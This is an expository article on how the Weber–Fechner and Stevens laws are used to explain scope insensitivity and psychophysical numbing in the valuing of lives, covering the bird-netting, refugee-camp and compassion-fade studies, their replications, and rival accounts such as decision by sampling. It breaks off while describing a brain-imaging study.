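# The Weber–Fechner law as an explanation of scope insensitivity

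## Weber's law, Fechner's law and insensitivity to scale

The Weber–Fechner law combines two nineteenth-century principles about perception. Weber's law concerns the smallest change that a person can notice in a weight, a light or a sound, and Fechner's law concerns how strong the stimulus feels. Under both, the same addition is less noticeable when the starting level is higher. Lighting a candle, for example, visibly brightens a dark room but not a sunlit one. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues argue that concern for human lives follows a similar curve, a pattern they call psychophysical numbing. If they are right, a basic feature of perception helps to explain scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a good or a harm much less than in proportion to its size. Alternatively, the way people value lives may merely resemble the law and have other causes.

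### Weber's law

In the 1830s and 1840s the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber tested how well people compare weights by touch and lengths by eye. The smallest difference they could detect grew with the magnitude they started from. Suppose that a person holding 5 kg can just notice an extra 0.1 kg. With 10 kg in hand the same person needs an extra 0.2 kg, and 0.1 kg passes unnoticed. The fraction stays at 2 percent. For a stimulus of intensity I and a just noticeable difference ΔI,

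ΔI / I = k

where k, the Weber fraction, is constant for a given kind of stimulus (0.02 in this example) and differs from one kind to another.

A person who compares two similar weights gets the answer right on some trials and wrong on others, so experimenters pick a success rate and call the difference that produces it "just noticeable". The value of k therefore depends partly on the rate they choose, as Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011) point out in *The Fechnerian Idea*.

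Weber's law is an approximation. It fails for very faint stimuli, and people discriminate between loud sounds slightly better than it predicts. *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes* (2025) pools studies of other animals, in which discrimination roughly followed the law on average, but individual estimates deviated widely in both directions.

### Fechner's law

Gustav Theodor Fechner wanted to measure sensation itself, and he saw in Weber's result a way to do it. The usual derivation starts from Weber's finding that a just noticeable step at intensity I has the size ΔI = kI. It then adds an assumption: every such step raises the sensation S by the same amount, c. Near intensity I, sensation rises by c for each kI of stimulus, which is a rate of c/(kI). Write K for c/k, let the steps shrink towards zero, and the result is

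dS = K dI / I

Now integrate from the threshold I₀, the faintest stimulus that produces any sensation, where S = 0:

S = K ln(I / I₀)

Felt intensity grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so equal ratios feel like equal steps. With a Weber fraction of 2 percent, about 35 just noticeable steps separate 5 kg from 10 kg, and another 35 separate 10 kg from 20 kg. Both doublings should feel like the same increase, although the second adds twice as much weight. Fechner illustrated this with a table of logarithms in *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860). Raising 10 to 11 adds 0.0414 to the logarithm, and so does raising 100 to 110. But adding 10 to 10 raises the logarithm by 0.3010, while adding 10 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.0043.

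Fechner added the equal-step assumption, which does not follow from Weber's data. Weber's subjects reported only whether they noticed a difference, so their answers don't show that the step from 5 to 5.1 kg feels as large as the step from 10 to 10.2 kg. Weber's measurements fit equally well with the assumption that each just noticeable step raises the sensation by a fixed percentage. Under that assumption, dS/S is proportional to dI/I, and integration gives a power of I instead of a logarithm. Dzhafarov and Colonius make the general point that Weber's law can be true while the equal-step assumption is false, and vice versa.

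The textbook derivation also contains a small inconsistency, which Dzhafarov and Colonius (2021), in *Fechnerian Scaling*, set out. Put one just noticeable step back into the finished formula, and sensation rises by (c/k) ln(1 + k), when the derivation began by assuming a rise of c. For k = 0.02 the discrepancy is about 1 percent, and it grows with k. In their reading the critics who seized on this had mistaken Fechner's argument. He started from a different principle, that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio. Call that difference F(y/x) for stimuli x and y. The difference from x to y plus the difference from y to z must equal the difference from x to z, so

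F(y/x) + F(z/y) = F(z/x)

and the logarithm is the only well-behaved function that satisfies this equation. Equal steps then follow from Weber's law as a theorem. This repairs the mathematics but leaves the empirical gap where it was, since the ratio principle is itself a claim about how differences feel.

*Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* (2025) recounts that Fechner considered Weber's law a law of perception, while Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, considered it a law of judgment that arises when people compare one sensation with another. On Wundt's view, the constant ratio could appear even if the senses themselves did not compress the stimulus.

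### Stevens's power law

A century after Fechner, the American psychologist S. S. Stevens set aside just noticeable differences and asked people directly how strong a stimulus felt. In his method of magnitude estimation, an experimenter might play a tone and call its loudness 10. A listener who finds the next tone twice as loud answers 20. Stevens averaged the answers of many people and fitted a curve of the form

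S = bIᵃ

where b sets the units and the exponent a depends on the sense. His exponents include about 0.33 for the brightness of a patch of light in the dark, 0.67 for loudness as a function of sound pressure, 1 for the length of a line and 3.5 for electric shock. Stevens summed up the principle as equal stimulus ratios producing equal sensation ratios.

At any starting intensity, doubling the stimulus adds a fixed amount, K ln 2, to the sensation under Fechner's law, but multiplies the sensation by a fixed factor, 2ᵃ, under Stevens's law. That factor is about 1.26 for brightness and exactly 2 for length. Over a short range the two curves can be hard to tell apart. If both laws give a sensation of 10 at some intensity and 12.6 after one doubling, then after three doublings Stevens's law, with an exponent of one third, gives 20 and Fechner's law gives 17.8. After ten doublings they give 101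 and 36. When the exponent is below 1, both curves show diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further unit of stimulus adds less to the sensation than the one before.

Many researchers came to prefer the power law because it fits more of the senses. Fechner's curve can only compress, as RIT's *Stevens' Power Law* notes, whereas a power function can also be a straight line, as for length, or accelerate, as for electric shock. Researchers had also found that adding up the just noticeable steps for two different sounds, as in Fechner's method, did not predict how loud each would seem. According to *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* (2020), Stevens held that direct estimation had made discrimination obsolete as a measure of sensation.

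His own method also rests on an assumption, that people use numbers in proportion to what they feel. If a listener calls a second sound twice as loud as a first, and a third sound three times as loud as the second, the listener should call the third six times as loud as the first. Listeners' judgments break this rule. *On the difficulty to think in ratios* (2021) treats people's trouble with ratios as a source of bias in magnitude estimation. An exponent below 1 may therefore partly reflect how people handle numbers. The same doubt applies to any study in which people express concern as a rating or a sum of money.

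### Discrimination, sensation and value

Weber's law describes how well people tell magnitudes apart, and Fechner's law describes how intense those magnitudes feel, a distinction Maes (2020) also draws in *Statistical mechanical foundation of Weber-Fechner laws*. Neither law describes how much people value the magnitudes, but writers who apply the laws outside the laboratory often conflate discrimination, sensation and value.

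Lifted weights show that discrimination and sensation can scale differently. Weber found that the just noticeable difference grows roughly in proportion to the weight, so people get worse at detecting an extra 100 grams as the load grows. Yet felt heaviness grows faster than the weight itself. Stevens's exponent for heaviness is about 1.45, so doubling a weight makes it feel about 2.7 times as heavy.

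Sensation can also increase while value falls. Each further spoonful of salt makes soup taste saltier, but a diner soon wants the soup less. Value can also follow Fechner's logarithmic curve for reasons unrelated to the senses. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the value of money to its owner grows with the logarithm of wealth, because a given gain matters less to a person who already has a lot. Fechner knew of this work. According to *Fact Sheet Research on Bayesian Decision Theory* (2014), he thought Bernoulli's derivation covered only the special case of utility, while his own derivation of the same formula applied to all sensations. The shared formula is weak evidence of a shared cause. If the value a person places on lives grows with the logarithm of their number, the reason might be how numbers feel to that person, or it might be closer to Bernoulli's.

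Weber's law in its original sense concerns just noticeable differences, so it doesn't apply to death tolls reported in print, where anyone who can read can tell 20,000 from 20,001. Extending Fechner's law to such numbers requires assuming that a written number evokes a feeling of magnitude, that this feeling grows less than proportionally with the number, and that people value lives according to the feeling rather than the number. Each assumption needs separate evidence.

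### Scope insensitivity and the birds in the oil ponds

The best-known demonstration of scope insensitivity comes from research that Exxon funded after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989. The company faced claims for environmental damage, and economists expected some of these to rest on surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect nature. The research examined whether such surveys can be trusted. For one experiment in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) recruited 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. Participants read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil in the American Southwest and that wire nets over the ponds would save them. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Participants then wrote down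 the most that their household would agree to pay for the nets each year through higher prices.

The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. These figures exclude refusals, answers that were not numbers and extreme sums, which left 281 to 288 people per group. Tests found no significant difference between the three distributions.

Proportional valuation would have required $8,000 for the largest number of birds, which few households could or would pay, so some shortfall was to be expected. But the answers are strikingly flat even compared with the compressed curves of psychophysics. The table starts from the $80 answer for 2,000 birds and extrapolates from it in three ways. The logarithmic column sets the threshold, where value is zero, at one bird, and the power column uses the exponent for brightness, rounded to one third.

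| Birds saved each year | Proportional | Power law | Logarithm | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $800 | $172 | $104 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $8,000 | $371 | $128 | $88 |

A logarithmic curve predicts an equal rise for each tenfold step, here about $24. The mean answer instead fell by $2 over the first step and rose by $10 over the second. Individual answers varied so much, with standard deviations between $132 and $187, that the variation could have hidden a small rise. One of the team's statistical models, which tied payments to household income, put the mean at $123 for 200,000 birds and about $80 for the smaller numbers. That difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. The team's better-fitting model put the three means at $59, $59 and $71.

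Two features of the design help to account for the flatness. Each participant saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with, whereas Weber's subjects always compared two weights. The questionnaire also described the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the flyway: "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". To a participant who attended to the shares, all three losses would have looked small. But a companion experiment by Desvousges and colleagues also found insensitivity to scale, without this complication. People asked to name a sum offered $144 on average for a programme against small oil spills and $95 for one that covered small and large spills alike, whereas any curve that rises with the size of the good, however compressed, predicts a higher payment for the larger programme. When the researchers instead asked for a yes or no to a stated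 price, the answers for the two programmes were statistically indistinguishable.

One can still fit a logarithmic curve to the three bird averages, but its slope is very shallow, about $4 for each tenfold increase in the number of birds. At that slope, the curve would reach $0 only twenty tenfold steps below 2,000, at a minute fraction of one bird. A sensible version of the curve has to include a large fixed amount that people offer for saving birds, whatever the number. This amount makes up most of the $80, and Fechner's law does not account for it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman attributes it to the picture of a single oil-soaked bird that the question brings to mind.

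## The case that lives are valued as the senses register intensity

In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) describes affect, the quick sense that something is good or bad, as an old means of detecting danger. Before people could calculate risks, they relied on affect to judge whether an animal in the bushes was safe to approach or murky water was safe to drink. It protected individuals and small groups from dangers they could see, but it did not evolve to register thousands of distant deaths. Slovic therefore expects affect to show the same diminishing sensitivity as the eye and the ear. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) compares a single endangered life to a whisper, which can be heard in a quiet room but not in a noisy one.

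On this account, people value what they feel, and numbers that evoke no feeling do not move them to act. Someone who hears separately of a plan to save 87 lives and a plan to save 88 will feel the same about both, and so will value them equally. The evolutionary argument gives a reason to expect concern for lives to follow a compressed curve, but it does not measure the curve or determine its shape. Slovic also suggests that the response may level off early, so that six children in need arouse no more concern than five. Fechner's and Stevens's curves never stop rising, so complete flatness would need a further explanation. Compassion collapse, in which total concern falls as the number of victims rises, would also need one, and Slovic accepts that the curve does not account for it.

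The name "psychophysical numbing" adapts "psychic numbing", the term the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used in 1967 to describe survivors of Hiroshima who, surrounded by horror, soon ceased to feel. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) separates the two ideas. Lifton's numbing is an emotional shutdown that helps survivors and rescue workers cope. Psychophysical numbing, which the paper describes as more cognitive or perceptual, requires no trauma, affects people who merely read about a disaster, and may lead them to worse decisions. By 2007 Slovic was attributing the curve to emotion and often using Lifton's term for it. The shift recalls the dispute between Fechner and Wundt over whether Weber's law belongs to perception or to judgment, and it leaves open which stage of the process is supposed to compress the value of lives.

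### The value function of prospect theory

The same curve appears in prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) propose that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that a value function converts the size of each gain or loss into subjective value. The function normally flattens as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) present the flattening as psychophysics applied to money, where an increase in a loss from $100 to $200 seems to matter more than a $100 increase in a larger loss.

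When Slovic first saw the function, he ran to Tversky and told him "This is terrible", because it implied that a life loses value when others are also at risk. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues illustrate this with two programmes that each save 1,000 people. One cuts a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000, and the other from 99,000 to 98,000. Because the function is steeper near zero, the first programme should seem far more valuable.

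This prediction depends on the choice of reference point. It holds if people think of a rescue as reducing a loss, so that they start from the full death toll and move back towards zero. If they start from nobody saved and count each rescue as a gain, sensitivity still diminishes, but saving 1,000 lives falls at the same point on the curve whatever the toll, so the two programmes should seem equally valuable. Prospect theory's curvature also comes from psychophysics, so its success in explaining choices about money is not independent evidence that feelings about deaths behave like sensations.

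### Why the proportion saved should matter

A logarithmic curve turns the loss version into an exact prediction. Suppose that people feel a toll of N deaths as k ln N. A programme that saves n of the N people lowers the toll to N − n, and its value is the drop in feeling:

V = k ln N − k ln(N − n) = k ln(N / (N − n))

Write p for the proportion saved, n/N, and the formula becomes

V = −k ln(1 − p)

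In this formula, value depends only on the proportion of the group saved, so saving half of 100 people is worth as much as saving half of a million. Saving 4,500 people is worth 0.526k in a group of 11,000 and 0.018k in a group of 250,000, which makes it worth about 29 times as much in the smaller group.

A power curve makes a milder prediction. If people feel a toll of N deaths as bNᵃ, the value of a programme that saves n lives is b[Nᵃ − (N − n)ᵃ], which depends on both the proportion and the number of lives saved. With an exponent of 0.32, the 4,500 lives count about 10 times as much in the smaller group.

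The logarithmic formula works only when the death toll is large and the programme prevents some of the deaths but not all. It assigns no feeling to a single death, since ln 1 = 0, although Slovic holds that the first life counts most. It also makes saving everyone infinitely valuable. A more serious problem is that the theory is hard to test. If a programme prevents a small proportion p of the deaths, the formula values it at −ln(1 − p), which almost equals p. A person who ignored feelings and compared percentages would therefore give nearly the same answers as a person with a logarithmic response to death.

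### War deaths and talk of death

Summers, Slovic and two colleagues measured the curve more directly, in research written up for Summers and Markusen's *Collective Violence* (1999). People judged the magnitude of wars from their death tolls, and their judgments followed a power curve with an exponent of 0.32, very close to Stevens's 0.33 for brightness. At that exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large (9^0.32 ≈ 2.02). Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, who report the result in a 1996 preprint, write "about three times", but that would require an exponent of 0.5. At 0.32, a war needs about 31 times as many deaths to seem three times as large.

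When the researchers presented the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, and judgments grew almost in proportion to the numbers. Dividing every toll by the same factor would change only the constant b, not the exponent. Wars differ in length, however, so converting to daily figures shrinks some tolls more than others, which may explain part of the rise. The result still poses a problem for the comparison with brightness, because it suggests that much of the compression comes from how the number is presented rather than from a fixed response to death.

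Outside the laboratory, *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) compares the amount of death-related language in each country's tweets with that country's daily Covid-19 deaths. A logarithmic curve fit the relationship best overall, after the analysts removed peaks caused by outside events. The paper concludes that public perception of the pandemic was logarithmic "or, at least, sublinear". But how often people mention death is a loose measure of how much they value lives. People also tend to talk less about any subject as the news becomes familiar, which could flatten the curve even if they were no less sensitive to each additional death.

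### The refugee camps

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues published the main experiments on rescue programmes in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* in 1997. The first two concerned Rwandan refugees in Zaire, many of whom were dying of cholera and other water-borne diseases.

In Study 1, 54 undergraduates imagined that they were officials of a small developing country with four programmes to consider. One programme would repair roads, another would create jobs, and the other two would each supply clean water to save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. Participants compared the programmes in pairs, but no pair contained both camps. On a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers favour the refugees, the small camp averaged 0.45 against the road and job programmes and the large camp averaged −0.20, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers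 then asked in which camp it was better to save lives, 44 percent chose the smaller, 14 percent chose the larger and 42 percent had no preference. Even the 22 participants who rated the two as equally good had given the small camp higher scores in the earlier pairs (0.93 against 0.41), although with so few people that difference narrowly missed significance.

Preferring the small camp could be sensible, because limited supplies might start a riot in a large, desperate crowd, or people cured in the large camp might catch the disease again. But only one participant mentioned riots and seven mentioned contagion, some of them as a reason to favour the large camp.

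Study 2 tested these worries with 162 students at the University of Oregon. Each read eight scenarios in which a small country could send a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 disease victims alive each day. The camp held either 11,000 or 250,000 people, and the plane's equipment had either a 100 percent or a 60 percent chance of working. Depending on how much clean water was already arriving, the plane would raise the share of need met in a small camp from 5 to 50 percent or from 50 to 95 percent, and in a large camp from 5 to 7 percent or from 93 to 95 percent.

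Participants rated the benefit of sending the plane at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send it to small camps 93 percent of the time and to large camps 59 percent. These figures exclude the 17 percent of participants who wrongly believed the plane would save substantially more lives in a small camp. Camp size affected the ratings much more than reliability did. Cutting the chance of success from 100 to 60 percent reduces the expected number of lives saved by 40 percent, yet it lowered the average rating only from 5.67 to 5.33.

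If participants had feared riots or reinfection, they should have marked down the large camps most heavily when little water was arriving. They did not, which is good evidence against both explanations. The same comparison also casts some doubt on the logarithmic curve. By the formula above, a plane sent to a large camp should count about 16 times as much when 93 percent of the need is already met as when 5 percent is, because the last deaths prevented lie on the steepest part of the curve. Ratings rose when more aid was already in place, but only from 5.27 to 5.73 on average, and the decision to send the plane barely changed (75 against 77 percent). The rating scale stops at 8, so it cannot show a sixteenfold difference, but it could have shown a bigger one than this, given how far ratings moved with camp size.

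### The minimum number of lives

In Study 3, another 165 Oregon students answered with numbers of lives instead of ratings, which allows a closer test of the curves. The students played the head of a charitable foundation that three medical institutions had asked for $10 million each. Each institution had developed a treatment for a different disease. The diseases had killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people in the previous year. For each disease, the students wrote down the smallest number of lives the treatment would have to save in the next year to merit the money.

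About 65 percent of students required the grant to save more lives as the disease grew, with median answers of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Slovic calculates that at those minimums the grant pays $1,111 per life saved from the smallest disease and $100 per life saved from the largest. Another 28 percent gave the same number for all three diseases, as people who value every life equally should, and their median was 100 lives. The remaining 7 percent followed no consistent pattern or required fewer lives for larger diseases.

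The table uses a new calculation to check these answers against particular curves, which Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues did not do. Starting from the median of 9,000 for the smallest disease, it shows how many lives the other two treatments would have to save under each curve to have the same value.

| Deaths in the previous year | Every life equal | Logarithm | Power law, exponent 0.32 | Median answer |
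|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 160,000 | 9,000 | 96,000 | 52,000 | 60,000 |
| 290,000 | 9,000 | 174,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

The medians fall between the two curves and closer to the power law. This gives some support to Slovic's idea, since the exponent comes from a different task. An exponent of 0.25 would fit better, with predictions of 61,000 and 98,000, but a good fit is much weaker evidence when the exponent is chosen after seeing the answers. The geometric means, which depend less on extreme answers than ordinary averages do, also lie between the curves.

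The calculation behind the fit excluded everyone who treated lives equally, and the fit may not describe many of the individuals who remained. Only 16 students, 10 percent of the sample, required the same proportion of victims to be saved from every disease, as a logarithmic response predicts. Another 91 lowered the proportion as the disease grew, but not by enough to keep the number of lives constant. Many of them lowered it only slightly. Such a student might ask for 50 percent of the smallest disease's victims to be saved, 47 percent of the next and 45 percent of the largest. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues suggest that these students picked a reasonable-looking percentage for one disease and then adjusted it for the others. That procedure can produce a smooth curve in the medians even if no individual's feelings follow that curve.

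The students then ranked the three treatments, this time knowing what each would achieve. The first would cut annual deaths from 15,000 to 5,000 (saving 10,000 lives, or 67 percent), the second from 160,000 to 145,000 (15,000 lives, or 9 percent) and the third from 290,000 to 270,000 (20,000 lives, or 7 percent). On both the logarithmic curve and the power curve, the first treatment has the highest value and the third the lowest. On the logarithmic curve, the first is worth about 15 times as much as the third. Of the 164 students who gave a ranking, 26 (16 percent) chose the order given by the curves, 99 (60 percent) chose the reverse, ranking the treatments by the number of lives saved, and 39 (24 percent) chose some other order.

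So most of the students who had demanded more lives from the deadlier diseases stopped favouring the small disease once they saw the numbers saved side by side. *Pseudoinefficacy* (2015) interprets the 1997 results as showing that the proportion saved dominates when people judge a programme alone, while the number saved matters more when they compare programmes directly. Slovic could reply that a direct comparison lets people override their feelings with arithmetic. If so, the curve describes how people judge a number when they have no better method, not necessarily how much they think lives are worth.

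### The replications

In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the two refugee studies with 4,799 online participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. Study 2 replicated in both attempts, but Study 1 did not replicate in any of three. In each attempt at Study 1, participants significantly favoured the large camp, where the programme saved a smaller proportion of the refugees. Ziano and colleagues call this reversal psychophysical sensitization.

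The table gives the effect of camp size as partial eta squared, the share of variation in the answers that camp size explains after excluding variation due to the experiment's other factors. This measure doesn't show which camp participants favoured, so the last column names it.

| Data collection | Partial eta squared | 90% confidence interval | Camp favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, original | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.28 | Small |
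| Replication 1a | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 | Large |
| Replication 1b | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.26 | Large |
| Replication 1c | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.17 | Large |
| Study 2, original | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.62 | Small |
| Replication 2a | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.66 | Small |
| Replication 2b | 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.27 | Small |

The original Study 1 had only 54 participants and a wide interval, so its result may have been a fluke. Three reversals in a row are much less likely to be due to chance. They are also a bigger problem for the theory than three null results would have been, because any compressed curve for death tolls, whether logarithmic or a power law, makes 4,500 lives count for more in the small camp than in the large one.

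Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible causes of the split, including whether people judge programmes singly or together, the procedure for comparing them, political ideology, knowledge, and a tendency to put one's own country first. Putting one's own country first could matter in Study 1, where aid to refugees abroad competed with roads and jobs at home, but it would produce a reversal only if it reduced support for the small camp more than for the large one. Whether people judge programmes singly or together does not settle the matter either, because Study 1 never asked people to compare the two camps directly and should therefore have favoured the proportion.

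The original questionnaires also differed in whether they stated percentages. In Study 2, participants read that the plane would raise the share of need met from 5 to 50 percent in one camp and from 5 to 7 percent in another. In Study 1, they read only the number saved and the size of the camp, and had to work out the proportion or feel the difference in scale themselves. If feelings about death tolls followed Fechner's curve, the small camp should have had the advantage in both studies, but the advantage has proved reliable only in Study 2.

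Study 3 has no direct replication on record. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists only the work of Ziano and colleagues, who did not repeat Study 3. But Slovic cites a similar result from 1999, when Friedrich and colleagues asked how many lives mandatory antilock brakes would have to save to be justified. People set a higher minimum when they read that braking accidents killed more people each year.

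## Other explanations of the same pattern

Slovic's account predicts a response that grows more slowly than the number of victims, but so do theories that don't involve the senses. People might rank a death toll against others they remember, feel less as the number of victims grows, or picture one victim and ignore the number. Each theory makes at least one prediction that doesn't follow from a fixed, compressed response to number.

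### Decision by sampling

Decision by sampling is the theory that people judge an amount by its rank among comparable amounts they recall. Psychologists developed it for quantities such as money, time and probability, and Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara (2009) applied it to deaths in *Distributions of observed death tolls govern sensitivity to human fatalities*. Someone who hears that 100 people have died thinks of other disasters, wars and accidents. If 100 exceeds most of the tolls they recall, the news is shocking. In the British Academy Review (2010), Olivola argues that the reaction comes only from these comparisons and not from a built-in scale of value.

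If people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they remember, diminishing sensitivity follows from the tolls they hear about. Most deadly events kill few people, so most remembered tolls are small. A rise from 10 deaths to 20 therefore passes many remembered tolls, while a rise from 1,000 to 1,010 passes hardly any.

The shape of the curve depends on how the remembered tolls are distributed. Let R(x) be the share of them that are smaller than x. Suppose first that they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to some maximum M, with as many between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. Then

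R(x) = ln x / ln M

This is Fechner's formula, with a threshold of one death and K equal to 1/ln M, yet the derivation involves only counting and ranking.

Olivola and Sagara found that actual tolls approximately follow a power law, in which large events become rare more quickly than this. In the simplest version, the share of tolls above x is x^(−α), where α is a positive constant, and the rank of x is

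R(x) = 1 − x^(−α)

This curve levels off because a toll can at most outrank all the others. The table compares the two curves, with M set at one million and α at 0.5 for illustration.

| Death toll | Rank if tolls are even on a logarithmic scale | Rank if tolls have a power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.83 | 0.997 |

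Every tenfold increase adds the same amount in the middle column, but in the last column the step from 10,000 to 100,000 adds less than 0.01. Ranking can therefore explain why very large tolls might all feel alike. Slovic needs something beyond Fechner's or Stevens's curve to explain this. Ranking fits the ratings of wars less easily, because those followed a power curve with an exponent of 0.32, which never levels off. It might still fit them if people compare wars only with other wars, among which large tolls are common. But ranking can reproduce any rising curve if the theorist is free to choose which tolls people remember, so a test has to measure those tolls or change them.

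Olivola and Sagara used search-engine data to estimate which death tolls people come across, and in an experiment they varied the deadly events that participants saw before making risky choices about lives. A made-up example shows why the events people have seen should affect their choices. One option will certainly kill 50 people, and the other has an even chance of killing 100 or none. A person remembers ten events, of which eight killed fewer than 50 people and two killed between 50 and 100. The certain loss has a rank of 0.8 because it is larger than eight of the ten remembered tolls. The gamble has an average rank of 0.5, halfway between 0 for no deaths and 1.0 for 100 deaths, so the person gambles. If only two of the ten events had killed fewer than 50, the certain loss would rank at 0.2 and the person would accept it.

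In the experiment, changing the distribution of events changed people's willingness to gamble with lives, which a fixed response to number cannot explain. Under Stevens's law, the constant b multiplies the value of both options and cancels out, so only the exponent affects the choice. With an exponent of 0.32, the certain loss of 50 lives feels 1.6 times as bad as the gamble, regardless of recent news. To explain the result, Slovic would have to let the exponent vary with recent experience, but then it would no longer describe a fixed property of human feeling.

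One possible reply is that the senses adapt too. A lamp looks brighter to someone who has been sitting in the dark, and some theories of perception hold that the brain tunes its responses to the range of stimuli it usually receives. If these theories are right, the same principle might shape both perceived brightness and concern for lives. Even so, the curve for lives would depend on the deaths people hear about, so it should change when news coverage of deaths changes.

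Olivola and Sagara also surveyed people in India, Indonesia, Japan and the United States. Disasters with very high tolls are more common in India and Indonesia, so people there should remember more of them and be better at telling large numbers apart. As predicted, sensitivity diminished more sharply among the Japanese and American respondents, who were also more willing to gamble with lives. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the four countries differ in many ways besides their disasters.

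The theory also offers a different explanation for the value function of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky had presented as psychophysics applied to money. Stewart (2009), in *Decision by sampling*, derives the function from the real-world distribution of gains and losses. Small sums are more common than large ones, so adding $100 to a small amount moves it past more remembered sums than adding $100 to a large amount does. If this is correct, the resemblance between choices about money and sensations of brightness does not show that they share a mechanism.

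However, the ranking theory explains the refugee camp results no better than Slovic's account does. Saving a given number of lives moves a small death toll past more remembered events than it moves a large one, so the theory also predicts that people will prefer to save lives in the small camp. The three replications that found the opposite are therefore evidence against both accounts.

### Compassion collapse

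Every curve considered so far rises, however slowly, but in compassion collapse total concern falls as the number of victims grows. The two patterns are easy to confuse because slogans about numbing often describe a fall when the evidence shows only that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues, for example, use both ideas to introduce *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, their analysis of over 100,000 mentions of death in news articles and social media.

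Compassion may depend on attention to a person, in which case it could actually fall as the number of victims grows. One child with a name and a face is easy to imagine, but a second child divides the attention, and a crowd is hard to picture as individuals. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the decline begins with the second victim. The researchers asked 208 students at a Swedish university how much of 70 kronor they would give to a hungry seven-year-old girl, to a nine-year-old boy, or to both. The average was 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the pair. Students also felt better about giving to one child (3.7 on a scale from −1 to 5) than to two (3.3).

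The gap shrank when the money was real. Another 168 students, who had just earned 70 kronor, gave an average of 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to two. That difference is significant at the 5 percent level only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. In another experiment, 107 students saw appeals for one, two or eight children while electrodes recorded their facial muscle activity. Donations averaged 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 kronor, respectively. Activity in the muscle used for smiling fell from 0.41 standardised units for one child to 0.12 for two and 0.09 for eight. Activity in the muscle used for frowning showed no significant trend, so the decline was in the pleasant feeling of helping rather than in distress.

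Västfjäll and colleagues found that students offered different amounts for the same number of children depending on how the children were described, which a response to number alone cannot explain. They offered an average of 31.8 kronor for one child and 20.0 for eight unrelated children, but 32.1 when the same eight appeared in one photograph as a family. Each group had only about 26 students, but the result suggests that people respond to the number of separate units they perceive, which can differ from the number of lives.

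In a last experiment, which concerned deaths instead of donations, 559 students at the University of Oregon chose between two responses to a chemical leak. One would kill 40 or 60 people with equal probability. The other had an even chance of killing 150 people, and otherwise would kill nobody or, in other versions, one, two or three named engineers. About half the students chose the riskier plan when it might kill nobody. That share fell to 34 percent with one engineer at risk, and was 33 percent with two and 40 percent with three. Västfjäll and colleagues see signs of both diminishing sensitivity and fading compassion. But the rise from 33 to 40 percent was not statistically significant. Adding the first engineer's death also removed any chance that nobody would die, and many students had given that chance as their reason for taking the risk.

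Larger replications of related work cast doubt on the idea that people give more to a single victim. An influential experiment by Kogut and Ritov found that people gave more to one sick child than to a group of eight. Majumder, Tai, Ziano and Feldman repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's studies with about 2,000 participants and did not find the advantage for a single identified victim. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, likewise found that people offered no more to an identified child than to statistical victims. They suggest that people may simply be insensitive to the number of victims. The donations in their study were hypothetical, and neither team repeated the comparison of one child with two. Still, these results make it less likely that giving generally falls after the first victim.

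### Brain responses and money offered

In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) looked for numbing and collapse in the brain. They scanned 25 British residents with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Participants read 200 short headlines, drawn from real events, about one to tens of thousands of people at risk of death in the United Kingdom or one of 56 other countries. Two seconds after each headline, they learned whether the people had lived or died. In another 100 trials, participants stood to lose credits in a lottery for £50 prizes instead.

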